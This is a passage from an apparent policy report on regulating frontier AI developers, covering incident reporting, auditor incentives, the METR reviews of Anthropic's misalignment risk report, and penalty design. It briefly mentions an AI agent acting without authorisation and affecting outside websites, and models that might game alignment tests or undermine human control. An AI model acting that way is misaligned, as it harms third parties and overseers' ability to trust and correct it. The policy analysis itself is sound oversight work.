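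Testers also need someone who can act on what they find. The British institute can warn the developer and ministers, and it can publish its findings. Mehta notes that neither CAISI nor the Commerce Department's export-control bureau has a mandate to collect compulsory AI incident reports or enforce a duty to file them. In 2025 the US government also shifted CAISI's focus towards standards and innovation and concentrated its testing on demonstrable cyber, biological and chemical risks.

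By contrast, the US Food and Drug Administration reviews evidence before a medical device goes on sale, keeps a public database of harmful events and can order recalls, as Rost describes. It has authorised more than 1,250 devices that use AI. Most of these do one narrow task that reviewers can assess, so the same procedures would not work as well for a general-purpose model. But the power to demand evidence and withdraw a product would be useful for both.

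The White House has tried to fill the gap by instructing companies to report. Cross reported that its AI task force responded to Anthropic's disclosures by demanding that companies immediately reveal unauthorised behaviour by AI agents, and called this "not optional". Companies that depend on the administration's goodwill may well comply. But no statute backs the demand, so it gives them no settled definition of what to report and could be dropped when policy next changes.

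### Secrets and paperwork

More disclosure could help attackers or competitors. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations whose websites Claude had affected, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are sound reasons to delay publication, but not to keep the details from a regulator that can store them securely.

SB 53 already separates what developers tell the public from what they tell the state. Developers may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from the documents they publish. They must keep the full version for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe and justify what they removed. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, so the public gets an anonymised summary instead. The California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*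 lists the first summary as due to the legislature on 1 January 2027.

Publishing only anonymised totals protects secrets but makes it hard to check the office's work. If the office receives three reports in a year, the total will reveal very little about whether officials responded well. California could publish a short account of each incident once the company has fixed the problem.

The other worry is that companies would flood regulators with documents, a tactic one expert described to Wei and colleagues. In Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts, for example, the first stage flagged 9.2 million, and the second stage, which used Claude as the reviewer, reduced these to the four cases the company already knew about. No agency could read even the flagged transcripts. Mehta suggests a standard form covering where the developer uses the model, the evidence of what it did and the state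 of security. A coordinator would sort the forms by severity and pass each one to a specialist group, and companies would not have to reveal trade secrets.

California defines an incident so narrowly that, for now, it is more likely to receive too few reports than too many. In the Carnegie report, Ziosi and the other contributors list how to sort incident information among the choices the state still has to make, but they also urge it to ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

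A regulator that relies on a developer's own filter has to know whether the filter works. Random checks would be little use for events this rare. If each of Anthropic's four cases occupied one transcript, a random sample of 10,000 would have about a 1 in 12,000 chance of including any of them. The regulator could instead plant 100 staged incidents in the logs and count how many the developer reports. If the developer reports 60, the regulator has good reason to think that real incidents are going unnoticed too. It can learn this without reading the company's confidential records.

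## Auditors chosen and paid by the companies they check

A regulator without the staff to check a developer's reports can make the developer hire an outside auditor. Governments already rely on private auditors to check company accounts, food safety and industrial pollution. These auditors have skills that the state may lack and cost it little, but they usually depend for their income on the companies whose failings they are supposed to report.

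People in AI use "audit" loosely for several different checks. An evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do, such as the share of a set of hacking tasks it completes. An audit checks the company's conduct or claims, for example whether it applied the safeguards that its safety framework requires for a model with that score. Certification is a formal decision that a product meets a standard, and often brings permission to sell it. A developer could pass an audit of its paperwork even if nobody had certified its model as safe.

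### Why a paid auditor may be lenient

An auditor has a conflict of interest if it could lose fees, access or future work by writing a critical report. Suppose an auditor expects a profit of 10 a year from a developer for the next four years, and a critical report would raise the chance of losing all of it by 50 percentage points. Writing that report would cost the auditor 20 in expected profit. If thorough tests also cost 2 more than superficial ones, the auditor would be 22 better off running superficial tests and not writing a critical report.

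Suppose someone re-checks one audit in five and catches every lenient audit among those re-checked. The penalty would have to exceed 110, or eleven years' profit from this client, to make honesty more profitable than leniency. If a public body assigned the auditors instead, a critical report wouldn't affect their future work, and any penalty above 10 would be enough.

Changing who pays the auditor is not enough. If the state paid but developers still chose the auditor, they could choose the most lenient one. Even an auditor the state selects and pays may achieve little if the developer decides what it examines, because a narrow audit can produce reassuring findings even if there are problems outside its scope. And if the developer controls publication, the public may never see a critical report. Judging an audit therefore requires knowing who selected the auditor, who paid, who set the scope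 and who could publish the findings.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The clearest evidence on changing how auditors are selected and paid comes from an experiment on Indian factories. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked for two years with the pollution regulator in the state of Gujarat. Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme had required plants with high pollution potential to submit an audit every year. The plants in the study hired private auditors, who were supposed to visit three times a year and measure emissions.

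The scheme's rules included strong safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off those that filed inaccurate reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Yet plants often paid less for an audit than its measurements would have cost, which suggests that auditors were skipping some of them.

All 473 eligible plants in two heavily polluted regions took part in the experiment. Duflo and colleagues randomly placed half the plants in each region under a new system with four features:

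1. Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers had assigned to it at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee, which covered proper measurements and left a modest profit.
3. A technical agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their readings were when compared with the re-checks.

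The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the agencies re-measured a random sample of these plants as well, which showed how accurate ordinary audits were.

Under the ordinary system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. Auditors' readings were on average 0.30 standard deviations lower than the re-checks (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Under the new system, auditors reported readings 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations higher, which closed at least half of that gap. False reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. The effect held when the researchers compared the same auditors working under both systems at the same time, so the new system hadn't simply attracted more honest firms.

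The plants also cut their emissions under the new system, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants. Those plants risked the most from an honest report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

The researchers introduced all four features together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They did find some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped by itself. They caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries. But the failure of the ordinary system is at least as relevant to AI as the success of the new one. Gujarat's ordinary system had accreditation, limits on repeat work and the threat of being struck off, which all sound like reasonable rules for AI auditors. Yet under that system, nearly three in ten audits falsely reported compliance.

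### Auditing something harder to measure

Re-checks worked in Gujarat because two people who sample the same chimney should get roughly the same number. No comparable measurement exists for the risk that people lose control of an AI system, as Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and it is hard to tell whether a model with good scores on alignment tests has merely learned to game them. If a second assessor disagreed with the first about such a risk, the regulator wouldn't know which was wrong. Paying auditors to agree with the re-check would then encourage them to guess what the second assessor will say.

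Much of an AI auditor's work would be more ordinary than this. An outsider can check whether a developer ran the tests it promised, kept its logs and restricted access to a model's weights, and a second outsider should reach the same answer. A regulator could copy Gujarat's system almost unchanged for these questions. For the harder ones, it could have the developer train a hidden flaw into a test model and see whether the auditor finds it, much as it could plant staged incidents in a developer's logs. This would measure the auditor's skill and effort, though an auditor who finds a planted flaw could still miss a natural one.

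Another difference is that Gujarat's regulator dealt with hundreds of plants, whereas only a handful of companies train frontier models and few organisations can assess them. If three auditors could do the work, each would expect to be assigned the same developer again soon, even if assignments were random. But the developer at least could not dismiss an auditor for a bad report.

### Delegated checks on the Boeing 737 MAX

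Under a programme that Congress mandated, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates part of the work of certifying an aircraft to manufacturers such as Boeing, as Good Morning America explains. Boeing employees known as "authorised representatives" carry out checks on the FAA's behalf. The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020).

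The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. The committee also found "inherent conflicts of interest" and documented several cases in which authorised representatives failed to give the FAA information that could have made the aircraft safer. Business Jet Traveler describes one representative who raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but did not report them to the FAA. The concerns did not lead to adequate design changes.

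Delegation was only part of the problem, because FAA managers also overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", as quoted in Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020). An independent check is of little use if the people who receive the findings are willing to set them aside. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, also said of the aircraft, "The problem is it was compliant and not safe." Even an honest auditor who tested only for compliance would therefore have passed it.

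The staff of the committee's Democratic majority wrote the report while lawmakers were pressing to reform certification. A single disaster also can't show how often delegated checks fail, though it does show how they can fail. A company employee who works for the regulator answers to both the regulator and the company, but only the company decides on promotions.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

AI has no certification system like this, but some developers let outsiders review their safety claims. In August 2026 Anthropic's *Risk Report* set out why the company thought its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. The company claimed, among other things, that the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe, pervasive misalignment was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that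 safeguards would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment.

In October, three METR researchers assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

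The reviewers found the model's limited capabilities a more convincing argument for its safety than its training and safeguards. But limited capabilities protect the public only until the developer builds a more capable model. The case for safety would then have to rest on the training and safeguards.

The reviewers also read the internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. These examples led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If they were right, a careful reader of the public report would have overestimated the monitoring and could not have discovered this without the review.

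Anthropic controlled the terms of this review and had the right to redact any part of it or veto its publication. Jurkovic and colleagues worked solely from the internal report and described their work as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers made minor changes after its feedback but kept all their conclusions. Their blunt criticism shows that a reviewer can be candid even when the client holds a veto. But a veto may still make a reviewer more cautious, and the public can't count the reviews that a company blocks.

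Five days before the review appeared, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it would give METR much deeper access for future work. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Weeks earlier, OpenAI had dismissed a researcher in a dispute over communication with METR.

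Anthropic also gave up its veto. Сизов (2026) quotes the new terms in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Under these terms, the company can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how it designs its models. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

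METR published the first results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching those conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

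Anthropic redacted nothing in the lightweight review but much of the basis for the thorough one, so the review with deeper access came with less complete public evidence. This is partly unavoidable, because an evaluator who sees more secrets has more to leave out. Anthropic also has a respectable reason for its redactions, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could intensify the race between developers. But the redactions also protect its commercial lead, and readers have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

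METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low. But METR disagreed with Anthropic on another point, because it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR is free to publish its disagreement but can't make Anthropic respond.

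Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to the company, has too few staff and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the detailed terms, and METR's later criticisms count against the claim that it is too close to the company to find fault. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because although Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, a bank has no power to remove its examiners.

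### Illinois's annual audit

Illinois will require outside audits from 1 January 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* says this applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year. Each developer must hire a qualified, independent third party every year to check whether it complies with its own safety framework. According to technology supplier Carahsoft's summary of the law, the auditor must not have a financial interest in the developer. A summary and a redacted report must be public within 30 days, and the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General also receive the results.

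The table compares this with the two systems in Gujarat.

| | Gujarat, ordinary system | Gujarat, experiment | Illinois from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the auditor | Plant | Random assignment | Developer |
| Who pays | Plant | Central pool | Developer |
| What the auditor checks against | Official pollution limits | Official pollution limits | Developer's own safety framework |
| Who receives the results | Plant and regulator | Plant and regulator | State authorities, with a redacted version for the public |

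Developers in Illinois choose and pay their own auditors, as companies did in the system that failed. A ban on financial interests keeps out auditors who own shares in the developer, but it can't sensibly cover the audit fee, so an auditor will still hope for next year's contract. Publication offers some protection, because other experts can criticise a superficial audit if the redactions leave them enough to read.

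The scope of the audits is the larger weakness. Auditors in Gujarat checked a plant against limits set by the state, but an auditor in Illinois will check a developer against the developer's own promises, which may be too vague to break. The 737 MAX passed a stricter kind of check, because Boeing did not write the federal rules that the plane had to meet.

The audit should still be useful where a framework contains a precise promise. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, an auditor with access to internal records could have examined OpenAI's evidence on the model's long-range autonomy. Auditors could also list the promises that were too vague to check, which would show legislators what the law should specify. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from transparency to verification. That is fair, although the audits would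 not verify that the models are safe.

### Independent assignment and its problems

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims now rely entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by assessors they select, and proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators. A clearinghouse could reproduce the main features of the Gujarat experiment if developers paid a levy into a common fund and the clearinghouse assigned the auditors, set their fees and re-checked a sample of their work. Developers would then have more reason to lobby the clearinghouse than to lobby the auditors, so the clearinghouse's independence would need protection.

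A less ambitious approach leaves the choice of auditor with the developer and regulates the relationship. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends public registers of conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and restrictions on the other services an auditor may sell to a client. These rules are common in financial auditing and are worth having. The restrictions on other services matter most for large consultancies, which could earn far more from advising a developer than from auditing it. But a developer could still replace an auditor who finds too much, and that threat was one of the incentives the experiment in Gujarat removed.

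Either approach needs qualified people, who are scarce. Demand is about to rise, because the six companies in September's White House agreement have promised to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies that build it, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, so a strict independence rule would exclude some of the most knowledgeable. An expert with shares in a rival could instead profit from an unfairly harsh report. A well-funded clearinghouse could pay experts enough to make selling their shares worthwhile. It could also start with the factual questions that ordinary security auditors can answer, and reserve the specialists for judgments about catastrophic risk.

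Accreditation would help buyers tell competent auditors from incompetent ones, but it also creates a business for whoever already holds it. In an article for Fortune, Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the White House agreement and takes up the question of who audits the AI auditors. The question is a good one, though Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain from a requirement to buy it. Accreditors would also have to keep revising their tests, because AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, as Krywko points out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

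Secrecy is harder to solve with money. Cotra argues that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgments, and an evaluator's private judgment is opaque to the public even when it is correct. One partial remedy would be to show the unredacted evidence to a second evaluator chosen by a public body, and to publish whether the two evaluators agreed. Readers still couldn't check the reasoning, but they would no longer depend on one organisation whose access the developer controls.

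A weak audit may be worse than none if people trust it too much. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a poorly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". A developer might cite a favourable audit to customers, legislators or a court even if the auditor had examined only a small part of its work. For example, a company could truthfully quote the agreement in METR's October review that risk was low and omit the reasons. A law could make this harder by requiring each public summary to state which models the auditor examined, what evidence the developer withheld and which conclusions would no longer hold for a more capable model.

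## When a sanction deters

A critical audit changes what a developer does only if ignoring it would cost more than complying. The standard way to work out how large that cost must be comes from economics. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of their time and resources. For a company that considers only its average gains and losses, a breach does not pay when

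*p* × *F* ≥ *G*

where *p* is the probability of a sanction, *F* is its size and *G* is the gain from the breach. The left-hand side is the expected penalty.

In the earlier example, testing cost a developer 20 and spared it losses of 10, so it saved 10 by skipping the tests. If skipping them carries a 5 per cent chance of a sanction, the penalty must reach 200 to offset that saving, because 5 per cent of 200 is 10. When the developer had a rival, skipping the tests was worth 40, so the penalty would have to reach 800.

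The probability that a company pays a penalty for a breach can easily be as low as 5 per cent, because several things have to happen first. That is the probability if outsiders detect a quarter of breaches, an enforcer acts on 40 per cent of those, and half of its cases succeed.

A regulator seldom knows how much a company gained, but it can base the penalty on the harm. In the example, outsiders bore 90 of the expected harm. At a 5 per cent chance, a penalty of 1,800 gives an expected penalty of 90, so the developer faces the full 100. It will take any precaution that costs less than 100 and skip any that costs more, which is also best for society. Becker likewise did not try to eliminate every offence, because enforcement has costs too.

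### What the laws charge

The three American state laws penalise large developers for the same four failures: not publishing or sending a required document, making a false or misleading statement about risk or compliance, not reporting an incident, and not following their own safety framework. Illinois also penalises them for not obtaining the annual audit. The penalty amounts come from Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* for California, the New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026), the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and, for the EU, the European Commission's *Article 101*.

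| Law | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Illinois, SB 315 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

These are maximums, and all four laws tie the actual amount to how serious the breach is. New York Law Journal (2025) called New York's stakes "modest". New York's original text allowed up to $10 million for a first violation, and an earlier version of SB 53 had an overall maximum of $10 million, according to the analysis for the California Assembly.

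California requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, as the text on AGORA shows, but its penalty clause covers only large frontier developers.

The European Commission can also fine a company for withholding documents or refusing access to a model. It must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and take into account any commitments the company made under the code of practice. PPC Land reported that the Commission's enforcement powers would apply only from August 2027 for models on the market before August 2025.

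### What counts as one violation

The most a developer can be fined under a "per violation" maximum depends on how violations are counted, and SB 53 doesn't define a violation. Suppose a developer promises two safeguards in its framework, then sells a model for 90 days without either. A court could count one violation for the framework, two for the broken promises or 90 for the days of non-compliance. For New York and Illinois, the table applies the maximum for later violations to every violation after the first, but those states' laws don't settle how to count them either.

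| Method of counting | Violations | California maximum | New York or Illinois maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One framework | 1 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Each safeguard | 2 | $2 million | $4 million |
| Each day | 90 | $90 million | $268 million |

California's AI Transparency Act, a separate law from SB 53, makes each day of non-compliance a "discrete violation" with a penalty of $5,000 (*Cal. Bus. & Prof. Code § 22757.4*). A developer could argue that legislators would have written the same rule into SB 53 if they had wanted daily penalties. The Attorney General could reply that a breach lasting three months is plainly worse than one lasting a day.

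A small penalty per violation can add up to a very large one if a court counts violations broadly. PPC Land (2026) reported that Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, partly under the state's consumer-protection law, seeking up to $10,000 per violation. If a court counted one violation for each of a million users, the maximum penalty would be $10 billion.

The EU avoids the problem by tying the maximum fine to turnover and treating a breach's duration as a reason for a larger fine. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives the Commission five years to impose a fine, and for a continuing breach that period starts only when the breach ends.

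### Revenue and the gain from a breach

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). That is about $185 million a day, or $1 million in under eight minutes and $3 million in about 23 minutes. The AI Now Institute, which argues for stronger regulation of the industry, says that penalties from agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission amount to "little more than a budget line" for many AI firms.

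The EU's maximum fine is 3 per cent of turnover in the preceding financial year. That is about 11 days of revenue for a company of steady size, but far fewer for one that is growing quickly. Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. If every quarter of 2025 had matched that, the maximum fine in 2026 would be $168 million, less than one day of the company's recent revenue. After four quarters at the 2026 rate, the maximum would be about $2 billion.

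Whether a fine deters a breach depends on what the company gains from that breach, so comparing the fine with the company's revenue doesn't show whether it will work. A huge company may gain almost nothing by publishing a document late, and a fine equal to eight minutes of its revenue could be enough to prevent that. Revenue is a rough guide to what a company can pay, but even there it can mislead, since Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter.

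Releasing a model early can be worth far more. Suppose a developer of Anthropic's size skips two months of testing that it promised in its framework. If the new model raises revenue by 1 per cent while on sale, and half of the extra revenue is profit, the early release earns about $0.9 million a day, or $55 million over 60 days. Both percentages are guesses, and the estimate leaves out customers the developer would otherwise have lost permanently to a rival. At a 5 per cent chance of a sanction, the penalty would have to reach $1.1 billion to offset the gain.

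The next table shows the largest gain that each penalty would deter.

| Penalty | 5% chance of a sanction | 50% chance of a sanction |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (one violation in California) | $50,000 | $500,000 |
| $3 million (a later violation in New York or Illinois) | $150,000 | $1.5 million |
| $168 million (EU, at the 2025 rate) | $8.4 million | $84 million |
| $2 billion (EU, at the 2026 rate) | $100 million | $1 billion |

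A single $1 million penalty would not deter the early release even if the developer were certain to pay it, because the estimated gain is $55 million. If the chance of paying were 5 per cent, the penalty would deter the release only if the true gain were less than a thousandth of that estimate. The EU's maximum penalty would be enough at the 2026 rate but not at the 2025 rate.

The same $1 million penalty is a much stronger deterrent against failing to publish a framework, because anyone can check whether a developer has published one. If a developer saved $200,000 in staff time by not writing a framework, even a 50 per cent chance of the full penalty would outweigh the saving. Breaking a promise about testing can be both more profitable and harder to detect, so SB 53's penalties suit its duty to publish a framework much better than its duty to follow one.

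Legislators could instead tie the maximum penalty more closely to the gain. An earlier Californian bill set it at 10 per cent of the cost of computing for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model that cost $1 billion in computing, the maximums would be $100 million and $300 million. Developers presumably spend more on models that they expect to earn more, so the cost of computing is a better guide to the gain than a flat sum. But at a 5 per cent chance of a sanction, these penalties would still deter only violations that gain the developer up to $5 million and $15 million respectively.

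### Sanctions other than fines

An injunction, a court order to do something or to stop doing it, can end a profitable breach even where the fine is small, because the company can't just pay it and carry on. New York's original text, which appears in Counsel Stack's *N.Y. General Business § 1422* (2026), provided for injunctions as well as fines. The section that takes effect in January 2027 mentions only a civil penalty, and the penalty clauses in California and Illinois are similar. States can still seek injunctions under other laws, as California has done in its suit over the Hugging Face break-in.

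The EU can go further and act against the model itself. Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a developer that refuses. In urgent cases it can act on preliminary evidence of a breach and keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. If a fifth of a developer's $185 million in daily revenue came from Europe, removing all its models there would cost it $37 million a day in sales. Over eight weeks, the lost sales would match a $2 billion fine.

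Under a licensing regime, a company may not sell a product until the regulator approves it. The AI Now Institute attributes much of the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) power to its control over whether a drug can reach the market. None of the six regimes licenses frontier developers in this way. Illinois comes closest in form, because from January 2027 a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. But the specific penalty for failing to file, $1,000 a day, is about what Anthropic earns in half a second.

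Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes. If outsiders in the example could always recover their losses of 90, the developer would face the full harm of 100 and spend 20 on testing. If they recovered only one time in ten, it would expect to pay them 9 and would still skip the tests. Testing is worthwhile only if the chance of recovery exceeds one ninth for a developer without a rival, or four ninths for one with a rival. Victims may struggle to recover that often when many people and systems contributed to an accident, and New York's law expressly preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible.

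Florida's suit also asks for disgorgement, which would make OpenAI hand over what it gained. This is a fair remedy but a weak deterrent by itself, because a company with a 5 per cent chance of losing a gain of 10 still expects to keep 9.5.

Shareholders pay a company's fine, while the manager who took the risk may keep the bonus. Personal sanctions penalise the manager directly. *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (Fischer, 2026) reports that Florida named Altman as a defendant alongside the company, and that the state's attorney general accused OpenAI of suppressing internal safety warnings. The FDA can bar people from the industries it regulates, permanently or for a fixed period, for conduct such as falsifying clinical records. Such a ban could deter an executive whose company can easily afford a fine. It could also make staff reluctant to put doubts in writing or to accept responsibility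 for safety at all, so it is best reserved for deliberate deception and similar misconduct.

### Whether bad publicity makes up for a small fine

Defenders of modest penalties can point out that a company loses more than the fine when a state finds it broke a safety law. The law firm Steptoe warns of lost goodwill among AI users. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's alleged breach was "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. Bad publicity can also bring further official attention. After the Hugging Face break-in, a coalition of 15 states demanded transparency and accountability from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

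The same arithmetic applies to reputation. A public finding that cut the developer's revenue by 1 per cent for two months would reduce its profit by about $55 million, as much as it gained from the early release. If the chance of such a finding were only 5 per cent, the loss would have to be 20 times larger to deter the developer, or about a fifth of its revenue for two months. An allegation can also do damage without an official finding, so the chance of bad publicity may be well above 5 per cent. But reputation is likely to deter least where a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who never bought the product.

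### The enforcement pyramid

*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, combines mild and severe sanctions in a pyramid of enforcement. At the base, where most cases should end, a regulator tries to persuade the company to comply. If that fails, the regulator moves up through warnings, civil penalties and criminal penalties to suspending and finally revoking the company's licence. It moves back down when the company cooperates. Ayres and Braithwaite thought this would preserve goodwill with companies that want to comply while restraining those that don't.

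An example shows why the mild steps depend on the severe ones. Suppose a company saves 10 by leaving out a safeguard, but loses that saving if it adds the safeguard later. The regulator sends a warning. If the company ignores the warning, there is a 50 per cent chance of a single fine of 15. If it ignores the fine too, there is a 10 per cent chance that the regulator will remove its model from the market, which would cost the company 500.

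Once fined, the company would add the safeguard, because continuing without it would mean an expected loss of 50 to keep a saving of 10. Ignoring the warning therefore gives the company an even chance of keeping 10 or losing 15, an average loss of 2.5, so it does better to comply straight away.

If the regulator could not remove the model, the company could pay the fine and still leave out the safeguard. Ignoring the warning would save the company 10 and cost it 7.5 on average, so it would ignore the warning. The power to remove the model makes the warning effective even though the regulator never uses that power.

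But the company must believe that the regulator would use this power. A regulator whose only serious sanction is closing a company will rarely dare to impose it, which is why Ayres and Braithwaite wanted many milder sanctions below it. The problem is acute for AI, because withdrawing a widely used model would also hurt the businesses and public services that rely on it. A threat to block the developer's next model would be more credible, since nobody depends on that one yet.

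The EU's powers come fairly close to a pyramid. The Commission can start with a structured dialogue and make a developer's promises binding, then request particular measures, impose fines and, in serious cases, seek the model's withdrawal from the market. If a developer breaks a binding promise, the Commission can reopen a closed case. As safeguards, a developer gets at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings before any fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The American state laws have the lower and middle levels of a pyramid, but their highest sanction is a civil penalty of a few million dollars.

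### The drawbacks of heavy fines

Heavy fines can encourage companies to hide their breaches. Suppose a developer discovers that it has broken a rule, the fine is 200, and the regulator has a 5 per cent chance of finding out unaided. Reporting the breach costs the developer 200, while hiding it costs 10 on average. Doubling the fine raises the average saving from hiding the breach from 190 to 380.

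Legislators can fix this by setting lower fines for breaches that developers report and higher fines for those they hide. If the fine for a hidden breach were 400 and the chance of detection were 5%, hiding it would cost the developer 20 on average. A fine of 15 for a reported breach would then be cheaper than hiding it, but still more than the 10 the developer gained from the breach.

SB 53 offers no fixed discount of this kind. If a breach led to a reportable incident, a developer that reported it might pay $1 million for the breach. One that hid the incident might pay $2 million if discovered, because failing to report is a second violation, so hiding would be cheaper on average unless the chance of discovery exceeded one half. In New York, where the second violation might cost $3 million, that threshold would fall to one quarter. A court could lower the penalty for a developer that reported,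 but the developer couldn't count on it.

A fine also can't take more than a company has. If a developer is worth 1,000 and has a 5 per cent chance of being sanctioned, no fine can deter a gain above 50. This limit matters most for catastrophes, which could bankrupt the developer before any court imposed a penalty. This is a good reason to penalise skipped precautions rather than wait for harm. If skipping a test caused a disaster once in 1,000 times, a penalty imposed only after disasters would have to reach 10,000 to deter a gain of 10. If inspectors caught 5 per cent of skipped tests, a penalty of 200 would be enough.

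When rules are vague, a severe penalty may also fall on a company that honestly misunderstood its duty. Suppose the authorities sanction 15 per cent of companies that break a vague rule and, by mistake, 10 per cent of those that follow it. Breaking the rule raises a company's risk by only five percentage points, so the penalty must still be 200 to deter a gain of 10. A company that follows the rule then pays 20 on average. If the rate of mistaken sanctions rises to 12 per cent, the penalty must be about 333 and the compliant company pays about 40.

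The EU's requirement of intent or negligence protects companies from some of these mistakes. SB 53 excuses inaccurate statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but it has no such exception for a company that fails to follow its framework. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI argued that its own wording was ambiguous. A billion-dollar penalty for such a disagreement would be hard to justify, and fear of one would push developers towards even vaguer promises. A regulator could instead publish its interpretation first and keep the largest fines for companies that then ignored it.

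Many of these drawbacks are smaller if a regulator raises the chance of a sanction rather than its size. A 50 per cent chance of paying 20 gives the same expected penalty as a 5 per cent chance of paying 200. The smaller fine is easier for a company to afford, gives it less reason to hide a breach, and does less damage if imposed by mistake. Becker noted a common view among people with judicial experience that changing the probability affects offending more than changing the punishment, though no prominent theory at the time explained why. Raising the probability costs more than raising the fine because it takes inspectors and lawyers. But only a few companies train frontier models, and they can help pay for their own supervision. Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of administering its law.

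## Who is allowed to enforce, and why they may not

A penalty, whatever its size, deters only if somebody is allowed to seek it and chooses to. In the earlier calculation, the enforcer acted on 40 per cent of detected breaches, and a developer that broke a rule had a 5 per cent chance of a sanction. If a second enforcer independently acted on 40 per cent as well, at least one of the two would act on 64 per cent, and the chance of a sanction would rise to 8 per cent.

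### What each law allows

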